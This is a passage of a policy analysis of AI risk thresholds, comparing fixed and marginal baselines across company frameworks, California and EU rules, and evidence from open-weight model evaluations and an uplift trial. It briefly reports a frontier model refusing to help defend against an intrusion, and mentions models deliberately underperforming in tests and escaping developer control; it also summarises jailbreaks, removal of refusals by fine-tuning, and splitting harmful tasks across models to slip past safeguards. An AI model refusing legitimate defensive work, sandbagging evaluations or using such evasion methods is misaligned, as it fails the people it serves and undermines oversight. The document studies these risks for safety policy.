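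AI could not shift this baseline, but other changes in the world could, and critics could still object to those shifts. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that compares company policies with government guidance, discusses Anthropic's tentative idea that, at a later safety level, the risk of misuse with AI should be roughly equal to the risk without it. IAPS considered an absolute limit better because the risk without AI is highly uncertain and may fluctuate. If terrorism became twice as common for political reasons, a developer using a relative rule could allow twice as much AI-assisted terrorism.

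### A fixed threshold with movable safeguards

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it classifies a model, but not when it decides how much protection the model needs. For that decision, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, and the competitor clause lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and 40% succeed with a new model when its safeguards are off. The model adds 30 percentage points, and OpenAI classifies it as High. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help, and the people they stop do no better than they would have in 2021. With the safeguards on, the model adds about 1.5 points. If a competitor's weaker protections led OpenAI to lower that 95% to 61%, the model would add nearly 12 points.

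| | Model's classification | Added over the tools of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | High | 30 points |
| Safeguards stop 95% | High | 1.5 points |
| Safeguards stop 61% | High | 11.7 points |

Every row has the same classification, so a reader who knew only that OpenAI measures against 2021 would not notice the change. If OpenAI used the clause, it would have to announce the change and judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase. But it could conclude that the extra 10 points make little difference to overall risk because a competitor's poorly protected model is already available.

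A fixed baseline limits risk only if it applies after the safeguards as well as before them. For example, OpenAI could promise that no released model, with its safeguards in place, will add more than two points over the tools of 2021. The threshold at the start of the process only decides which models get a closer look, and it becomes less informative as models improve. Once every frontier model exceeds it, the release decision depends entirely on the safeguards.

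### What legislators compare with

California law indirectly uses a baseline without AI. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risks from information that a model gives out if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model.

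A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model's answer falls outside the definition. This is close to the principle in Anthropic's 2023 footnote, and like that baseline it isn't tied to a date. If someone published a chatbot's instructions on an ordinary website, the website might well count as a source other than a foundation model. The exception covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack itself.

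SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a similar exception with a narrower exclusion. It disregarded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered" model, meaning one above certain levels of computing power and training cost. Models below those levels would have counted as ordinary sources, so the baseline could have risen as they became more capable. The wording of SB 53 largely prevents this.

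SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they set their thresholds, and to follow it. SB 53 defines the harm precisely but sets no maximum probability for it, so a company can comply without having any numerical limit on risk.

European rules come closer to requiring a limit, but leave its level to the companies. A December 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, asked developers to state when they would not proceed. This included cases where they failed to keep risk below an unacceptable level, or failed to reduce it appropriately even below that level. Nuclear operators have a similar duty to reduce risk in the middle band.

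Under the final Code of July 2025, companies write their own criteria for accepting systemic risks. They divide each risk into measurable tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by these criteria. Two companies could follow the Code faithfully with very different limits, but each must still judge whether the risk is acceptable, which is a different question from whether the latest model made it much worse.

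### A baseline can go out of date

Critics of fixed baselines, including the Frontier Model Forum, point out that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison with the tools of 2021 will look odd in 2031 and will be hard to carry out. Researchers would need a search engine without AI summaries and a web without AI-written pages, and many of their volunteers would have spent years learning from chatbots.

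Part of the answer is to hold only the AI fixed. A baseline of "the world in 2021" becomes outdated in every respect, while "today's world, with no AI newer than 2021" does not. Suppose that 10% of novices succeeded at a dangerous task in 2021, and that since then either DNA manufacturers have started screening orders more carefully or laboratory equipment has become cheaper and easier to use.

| Change since 2021 | Success today without newer AI | Success today with the new model | Rise since 2021 | Rise due to newer AI |
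|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better screening | 6% | 15% | 5 points | 9 points |
| Easier equipment | 14% | 19% | 9 points | 5 points |

In the first row, better screening hides part of what the model adds. In the second row, the comparison with 2021 counts the equipment's effect as part of the model's. To measure what AI contributes, a developer should use the last column and update everything in the baseline except the AI. Anthropic's wording, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, allows this. OpenAI's "tools available in 2021" is stricter because it also excludes later tools unrelated to AI.

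The relevant figures for total risk are the success rates themselves. The danger is greater in the second row, where the success rate is 19%, even though newer AI adds less there. A cap on total risk would require action on that danger whatever its cause, while a cap on AI's contribution would not.

A fixed baseline can still be changed. If a vaccine made an old virus harmless, it would be pointless to keep restricting help with that virus just because the help was unavailable in 2021. The person responsible for the limit could raise it, and should explain why. That requires someone to decide that society can now cope with more, whereas a baseline that moves with each release rises without such a decision.

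### Where the number comes from

The number is partly arbitrary, judging by the limits used in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances treated a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set those two thresholds at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict for the same number of deaths.

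Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Others have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Copying would be risky for AI, because a limit designed for one plant can have strange results when applied to the whole world. Many regulators accept a chance of death of 1 in a million per year for an individual. If AI posed that risk to all of the roughly eight billion people on earth, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing eight million people at once would give the same expected number. Few people would accept that risk just because it meets a limit designed for people living near a chemical plant. This is one reason many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people.

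Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for one person, and harder for a whole society, to decide how much a life is worth, how to count future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. But they argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. A company that allows any increase in risk short of "meaningful" also has a numerical limit, but nobody outside the company can see it, and the company itself may not know what it is.

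A somewhat arbitrary limit is less of a problem than one that can be adjusted at the moment of decision. Reasonable people could defend a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and either would stop a developer from accepting 1 in 100 after a series of small steps. Choosing the limit through a legitimate process matters more than finding a uniquely correct number, so Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set it eventually, perhaps after consulting the public.

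### When the limit has already been passed

A cap on total risk has a more serious difficulty. Suppose the limit is a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and a careless company's models have already pushed the total to 1.2%. A careful developer now wants to release a model that adds no risk, or even draws some users away from the careless company. Applied mechanically, the cap would block this release and leave the careless company's models on the market. That would punish the wrong company, and if stopping the careful developer cannot bring the total down, it would lose its business without making anyone safer.

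One answer is to say in advance what happens above the limit. Releases that lower total risk could continue, and the rest would have to wait. A regulator could also combine a ceiling with a cap on each change, as some nuclear regulators do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold need not stop a release automatically, but could require the company to run further in-depth tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. These responses are weaker than a ban, but they can still be used after the limit has been passed.

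The other kinds of limit mostly avoid the difficulty, because they apply to each model separately. A competitor can't use up a developer's allowance of two points over the tools of 2021, or cause the developer's model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. But nobody directly limits the total risk, which matters more for some types of harm than for others.

A limit on the risk from each model can hold down the total risk of misuse fairly well. Suppose every available model, with its safeguards, raises a novice's chance of success by at most two percentage points over the tools of 2021. A novice who uses the best of ten such models gains at most two points, not twenty. The protection isn't complete, because a novice might do better by combining several models, and more people might try. But another release within the limit would not raise the limit for the next one.

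For a danger such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, the risks from different developers add up. If ten developers each keep their own annual risk to 0.1% and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. With a hundred developers, it is about 9.5%. The total risk grows even if every developer stays within its limit, so someone would have to tighten the individual limits as the number of developers grew to keep the total from rising.

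No company can impose a fixed limit on its competitors. Anthropic says the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Where this happens through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to try to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. In the meantime, a company can still keep a limit on its own models if it is willing to accept the disadvantage when others don't.

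## Whether another comparable model adds risk

If a developer keeps strong safeguards while a competitor offers an equally capable model with weak ones, the developer may lose customers without making anyone safer. Defenders of the marginal risk approach assume that once people can get a dangerous ability from one model, another comparable model changes little. Anthropic gave this reason for its former competitor clause, writing that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" (quoted by Williams and colleagues).

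The premise that another comparable model adds no risk is closest to true for deliberate misuse by people who already have a good substitute. For accidents, it is true only if the new model's users switch from an equally unsafe one. It is mostly false for AI systems that escape human control.

### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to the level of a competitor's, when the two companies' models are equally capable. They give three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same, and don't claim that the list is complete:

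- People who want to do harm know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An invented example shows why the first two matter. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a chatbot. Forty of them know about a poorly protected model and can use it, and 10% of those succeed. The other 60 use a popular chatbot with strong safeguards, and 2% of those succeed. The expected number of successes is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2. If the popular chatbot's owner lowers its safeguards to match, the number rises to 10, even though the poorly protected model was already available. If 90 people had already been using the poorly protected model, the number would rise only from 9.2 to 10.

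Whether attackers know about the weaker model probably depends on the kind of attack. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai warned in August that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A criminal who follows the field would almost certainly have heard about this. A novice with a vague interest in poisons may know only the most famous chatbots, and would benefit more if the safeguards on one of those became weaker.

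Switching models can be easy for people with the right skills. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that when attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to help with the defence, so the company used Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2. A skilled attacker whose chatbot refused could do the same. But Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models like GLM-5.2, so it is hardly a typical user.

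Price is not much of an obstacle either. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the costs of long simulated cyberattacks at developers' advertised prices. Each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for using a model on its developer's servers, where the developer could watch for misuse. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model independently. Concordia AI and Z.AI note in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect this danger to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

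The evidence against the third condition is more direct. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can divide a harmful task between a capable model with strong safeguards and a weaker model with few. The capable model receives only requests that look harmless, so its safeguards are unlikely to block them. In one experiment, two models together succeeded 43% of the time, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Success rates generally rose as either model became more capable. The exact figures may not apply to current systems, because a language model judged the results and the models tested are now old.

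A developer that tests only its own model would miss this danger. The new model might never give a harmful answer and still add considerable risk by supplying an ability that the unprotected models lack. However, Jones and colleagues explain that an attacker benefits from combining models only if they have different strengths, so two identical models would offer no more than one.

Models that look comparable often have different strengths. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published scores for several models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of hacking puzzles, Opus 4.8 scored 48% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A developer that ran only the first test would conclude that the two models were about equal.

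### How OpenAI tested its open-weight models

OpenAI considered existing models when it decided whether to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

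To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI did not release these altered models.

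Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, the method Jones and colleagues had studied. They also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

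| Area | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others; similar on average in tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Generally the most capable, but often by a small margin; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek in SecureBio's tests |
| Cybersecurity | Never better | Not compared |

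In the hardest cybersecurity tests, which simulated attacks on whole networks, every model failed unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also compared the original gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other open models in biology. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

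The comparison with open models was slightly unfair to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not train the other open models for misuse, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. If they had, the lead of gpt-oss would probably have been smaller. Some of the differences were within the margin of error. However, the researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

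Besides comparing gpt-oss with released models, OpenAI assessed it against a High biological threshold. That threshold is measured against the tools of 2021, so other companies' releases could not make gpt-oss pass that part of the assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability in small steps.

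### What people could already download in 2026

The premise holds only if a comparable model already exists. AISI tested this for cyberattacks by identifying which earlier closed models performed about as well as the leading open ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones. For most of 2025, AISI had found open models to be 6 to 10 months behind, so they seem to be catching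 up.

A few months' lag can still mean a large gap in ability, so an open model that matches an earlier closed model may not be comparable to the latest one. CAISI put the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, an open model, close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model of February 2026. But on the test of building attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57%.

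Many of the open models also have weak safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious cyber purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks. The difference may come from how testers phrased the requests, since attackers and defenders often need the same technical help. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. In any case,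 an attacker who runs an open model can remove its safeguards.

By late September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their results do not mean that open models in general had caught up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and CAISI but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

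The premise is more convincing about misuse of abilities that open models already have than of those found only at the frontier. If GLM-5.2 can carry out an attack, a company that refuses to help with the same attack will stop few skilled people. But an unprotected model that is five months ahead of every open one gives attackers new abilities. If those abilities made ten more serious attacks possible each month until an open model caught up, releasing the model five months early would add 50 attacks, and releasing it a week early would add two or three.

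Defenders can use those months. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect software, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs. If a company had assumed that a comparable open model was inevitable and so released its own without safeguards, defenders would have lost that time. AISI's figures also cover only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. A company making the same argument about biological weapons needs separate evidence.

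### Accidents grow with the number of users

An attacker needs only one model that will help, but accidents happen to ordinary users, and more use of an unsafe model causes more accidents. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and conversations that worsen a user's mental health.

Suppose one company's chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in a million conversations, and a competitor's does so three times in a million. If the first company has 500 million conversations a week and lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, the number of harmful answers rises from 500 to 1,500 a week. The competitor's bad record does not reduce that increase. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

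If a new chatbot is exactly as unsafe as an existing one and all its users switch from that one, the number of accidents stays the same. If half its users had never used a chatbot before, their accidents are additional. If its users come from a safer product, the total rises even though nobody new is using AI. To claim that releasing the chatbot adds no accidents, a company would need to know where the users will come from, which it can't learn by comparing two models' test scores.

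Open-weight models can also cause accidents in other companies' products. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that many applications may rely on the same few open models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. Companies that build on a model can accidentally weaken its safety training when they fine-tune it on harmless material.

### Two chances of losing control

Williams and colleagues write that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model could double that probability. This is almost exactly right if the chances are independent, as with the two careless virus laboratories, and in that case the premise fails. They also say that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

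But developers use similar technology, so the chances are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the training method they all use has a hidden flaw, and that each model has a 50% chance of escaping if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Each model still has a 1% chance of escaping overall, but each additional model adds less risk than it would if the chances were independent.

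| Assumption | One model | Two models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 1% | 1.99% | 9.6% |
| A shared flaw that affects each model half the time | 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| A shared flaw that affects every model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, another model adds nothing to the chance that at least one escapes, so the premise holds for that probability, though ten escaped models might do more damage than one. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. A developer that relies on the last row would have to argue that its model will fail in exactly the cases where its competitors' models fail, which is a weak defence of a release.

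Making a model's weights public may not make loss of control much more likely. Concordia AI and Z.AI see no substantial evidence that it does, so they left loss of control out of their list of risks. But they were comparing open and closed releases, which is a different question from whether another model adds risk.

Developers do assess loss of control by comparing new models with existing ones. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with existing open models and judged its effect to be limited for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An attacker who already has another model may gain little from Beam. But a new model could escape even if existing models do not, and even if it is no more likely to escape than they are.

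### When no single developer makes much difference

The premise that another comparable model adds little risk can look more convincing when the overall danger is high. In one example from the debate over marginal risk, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making their system safe. All three are equally likely to be first, and the first system determines the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later.

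With *n* developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ. There is a 90% chance that the first one is unsafe, so the risk of catastrophe is

*risk = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9*

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

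If the third developer leaves, the risk falls by only 2.88 percentage points. The three are identical, so the same is true of each of them. Together, these contributions come to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28%, all of which would disappear if all three stopped. About nine-tenths of the risk is therefore missing from the developers' calculations of marginal risk.

A catastrophe is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them changes little. This effect almost disappears when the risks are small. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, removing either one cuts the total risk almost in half. A developer that calls its contribution negligible because others would cause the catastrophe anyway is therefore implying that the others are very likely to cause it.

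The example is deliberately simple and leaves out how competition affects safety. If the third developer made everyone hurry, so that the chance of a safe system fell from 10% to 5%, the risk would rise to 94.24%. A more careful third developer could lower the risk instead, but it would need about a 19% chance of making its own system safe, nearly twice that of the others, just to bring the total risk back to 86.4%. People who join a frontier company to improve the odds are claiming that it will lower the risk, which depends on the company being more careful than its competitors rather than comparable to them.

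The example also leaves out agreements between developers. Each developer acting alone can remove less than three points of risk, but an agreement among all three could remove all of it. All three might want one, because a developer that believed these figures would have good reason not to build the system even without competitors.

Courts have faced overdetermined harm in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the five companies that run the mines protects its workers. Each can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four, since preventing the illness would have required at least four of the five to protect the worker.

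Under the usual legal test, a company is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct, so all five companies would escape liability. According to Williams and colleagues, courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker. These courts set aside the usual test when several parties contribute to the same harm.

Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, for instance if several models contributed to sexual images of someone made without their consent, though they did not do a full legal analysis. They consider the case for liability particularly strong against a company that protects against a danger and later weakens that protection because a competitor has weakened its own. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had once taken precautions against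 it.

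## Whether total risk can be measured well enough to enforce a limit

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is of little use if nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100. Defenders of comparison think AI companies can't tell them apart. Even Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, accept that differences in risk are generally easier to measure than total risk. If the defenders are right, a company that wants to base its decisions on evidence has to work with differences.

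Total risk is hard to measure, but researchers can estimate it roughly in some cases. Some differences in risk between a new model and those already released are as hard to measure as the totals they come from.

### Comparing two systems without knowing the right answers

Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, who proposed the MARIA method, call absolute risk thresholds "rarely workable in practice". A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what he would have done on bail, so it can't tell whether jailing him was a mistake. Some other organisations could easily check how often their staff make mistakes but would rather not know.

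The method compares a new system with the one it replaces in up to three ways. Evaluators can repeat or reword an input and check how stable each system's answers are. They can compare how well and how efficiently the systems do the job. They can also set the systems against each other in automatically scored games, such as one in which each tries to persuade the other.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two at an organisation where two people score each written application, and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two people with a language model. The researchers could compare the model with human reviewers without knowing which applications deserved to succeed. Human and AI scores were both stable, although rewording an application affected the AI's scores slightly more. The AI agreed with a human reviewer less often than two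 humans agreed with each other, and its scores may have slightly favoured large suppliers.

These findings are useful, but they show differences in behaviour, and someone must still judge whether those amount to differences in risk. If the AI disagrees with the human reviewers, it may be making mistakes, or the humans may share a bias that it lacks.

The method also assumes that the total risk under the old process was tolerable. This is reasonable for a review process that has run for years without a major failure. For frontier models, it would mean assuming that last year's models were acceptably safe, which critics of comparison dispute.

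Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a developer can't quantify absolute safety, they suggest claiming that the new version is at least as safe as the previous one. They acknowledge that such comparisons weaken the deductive basis of the argument. In one of their examples, a language model does as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year, so the developer infers that it is safe too. But a year is too short to rule out rare harms, because a model with a 10% annual chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of getting through its first year without one.

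### Building an estimate of the total

Researchers at SaferAI describe how to estimate a total in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed the method mainly on cyberattacks:

1. They choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, represents past attacks and covers the ways language models might help.
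2. They break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. They estimate these quantities for a world without language models, and an expert reviews the results.
4. They choose benchmarks to stand for a model's abilities.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if a particular benchmark task were the hardest that the model could reliably solve. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a range as well as a best guess.
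6. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and combines them into a distribution for the total.

The following figures are invented and leave out the ranges.

| | Without language models | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then taking control | 50% | 60% |
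| Chance of then causing damage | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million |

A rough estimate of total risk is good enough to enforce a limit if it is far enough from that limit. Suppose the number of groups, the attacks per group, the overall chance of success and the damage could each be half or double the best guess. If the errors are independent, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about $14 million to $216 million. That range is clearly below a limit of $1 billion and clearly above a limit of $5 million, but a limit of $50 million falls inside it, so nobody could tell whether the total exceeded that limit.

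The errors may not be independent. The SaferAI researchers warn that all the risk estimates will be too low at once if testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities or if the model deliberately underperforms. If one mistaken belief pushed all four quantities in the same direction, the range in the example would widen to between $3 million and $860 million.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove this uncertainty. If there were really 25 groups without language models and 30 with them, both totals would halve, and so would the difference, from $34 million to $17 million. The ratio would stay at 2.7. Subtraction does cancel an error that adds the same amount to both totals, such as a forgotten type of attack that AI doesn't affect.

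Comparing a new model with those already released often makes the relative increase in risk easier to measure. But a rule that allows a relative increase at each release lets risk grow exponentially. To state the increase in absolute terms, a developer needs to know the starting level of risk about as well as someone enforcing a fixed limit does.

### Whether an expert would notice a false estimate

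The SaferAI researchers tested their review process on one cybersecurity expert. They sent him a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities to review and warned him that some might be false. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them.

| Step in the attack | Original | Falsified | The expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
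| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The expert questioned all three planted errors, each time in the right direction, and the researchers concluded that the process worked as planned, at least for cyber risks. The test is limited support for that conclusion because it used one expert, who knew to look for errors and raised only mild objections to two of them. The researchers had also marked the evidence for all three original estimates as weak. A reviewer who spots planted errors gives some protection against careless mistakes, but the original estimates could still be far from the truth.

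Experts are also scarce, and a single risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. The researchers therefore had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates followed similar trends to those of one of two groups of human experts, though the researchers acknowledge that both sets of estimates could be wrong.

People can check estimates of frequent harms against events. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once language models can solve nearly all of the BountyBench benchmark, attackers will carry out many more ransomware attacks that also steal the victim's files. The researchers expect firms that track cybercrime to notice such a rise. If there is no rise, the researchers will have reason to revise the risk model, although it is hard to link a change in crime to a particular level of AI ability when both keep changing.

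The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. Thirty years without a given type of attack rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 10%. Ruling out an annual chance above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without an attack, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

The researchers say their method doesn't produce the single figure for total risk that they would ideally compare with a limit. They had to make the scenarios detailed enough for experts to estimate, so they covered fewer of them. They also expect to underestimate the total when a few extreme events cause much of the harm. If the risks from the modeled scenarios add up to more than a limit, the total probably exceeds it too, but a sum below the limit is less conclusive.

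### What a trial with people costs

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people instead of asking experts to estimate it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access without AI tools, and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

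The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Based on average attendance, the volunteers spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Nine completed the core sequence of three tasks, five of those with the internet alone (6.6%) and four of those with language models (5.2%).

With so few successes, the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them could plausibly be from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without the models is 6.6%, the models might have cut it to below 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, so their trial was too small for the rates they found. By the usual calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, and one with the same chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points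 would need about 2,750 in each.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This provides a rough bound, since a tenfold increase is very unlikely for people like these volunteers using models from mid-2025. The models may have helped in ways that the final success rates didn't capture, because people who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

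Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The volunteers had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded an image to it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that could make a real attempt harder.

The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the industry produces three or four record-setting models in that time. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave them to the volunteers partway through. Trials are therefore too slow to test every model before release, but they can show how well faster tests predict what people achieve, so developers know how much to rely on those tests.

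### Keeping a control group without AI

Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to keep the control group from using AI, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Excluding those four people didn't change the conclusions.

As AI spreads, more of the control group is likely to get help from it. If half the group got the full benefit of the new model, researchers would measure only half the true difference.

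Researchers could reuse the results of an old control group, since nobody can contaminate a trial that has already finished. But with only 76 people, the true rate behind the 6.6% result could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. New volunteers might also have different skills or better equipment than the old group.

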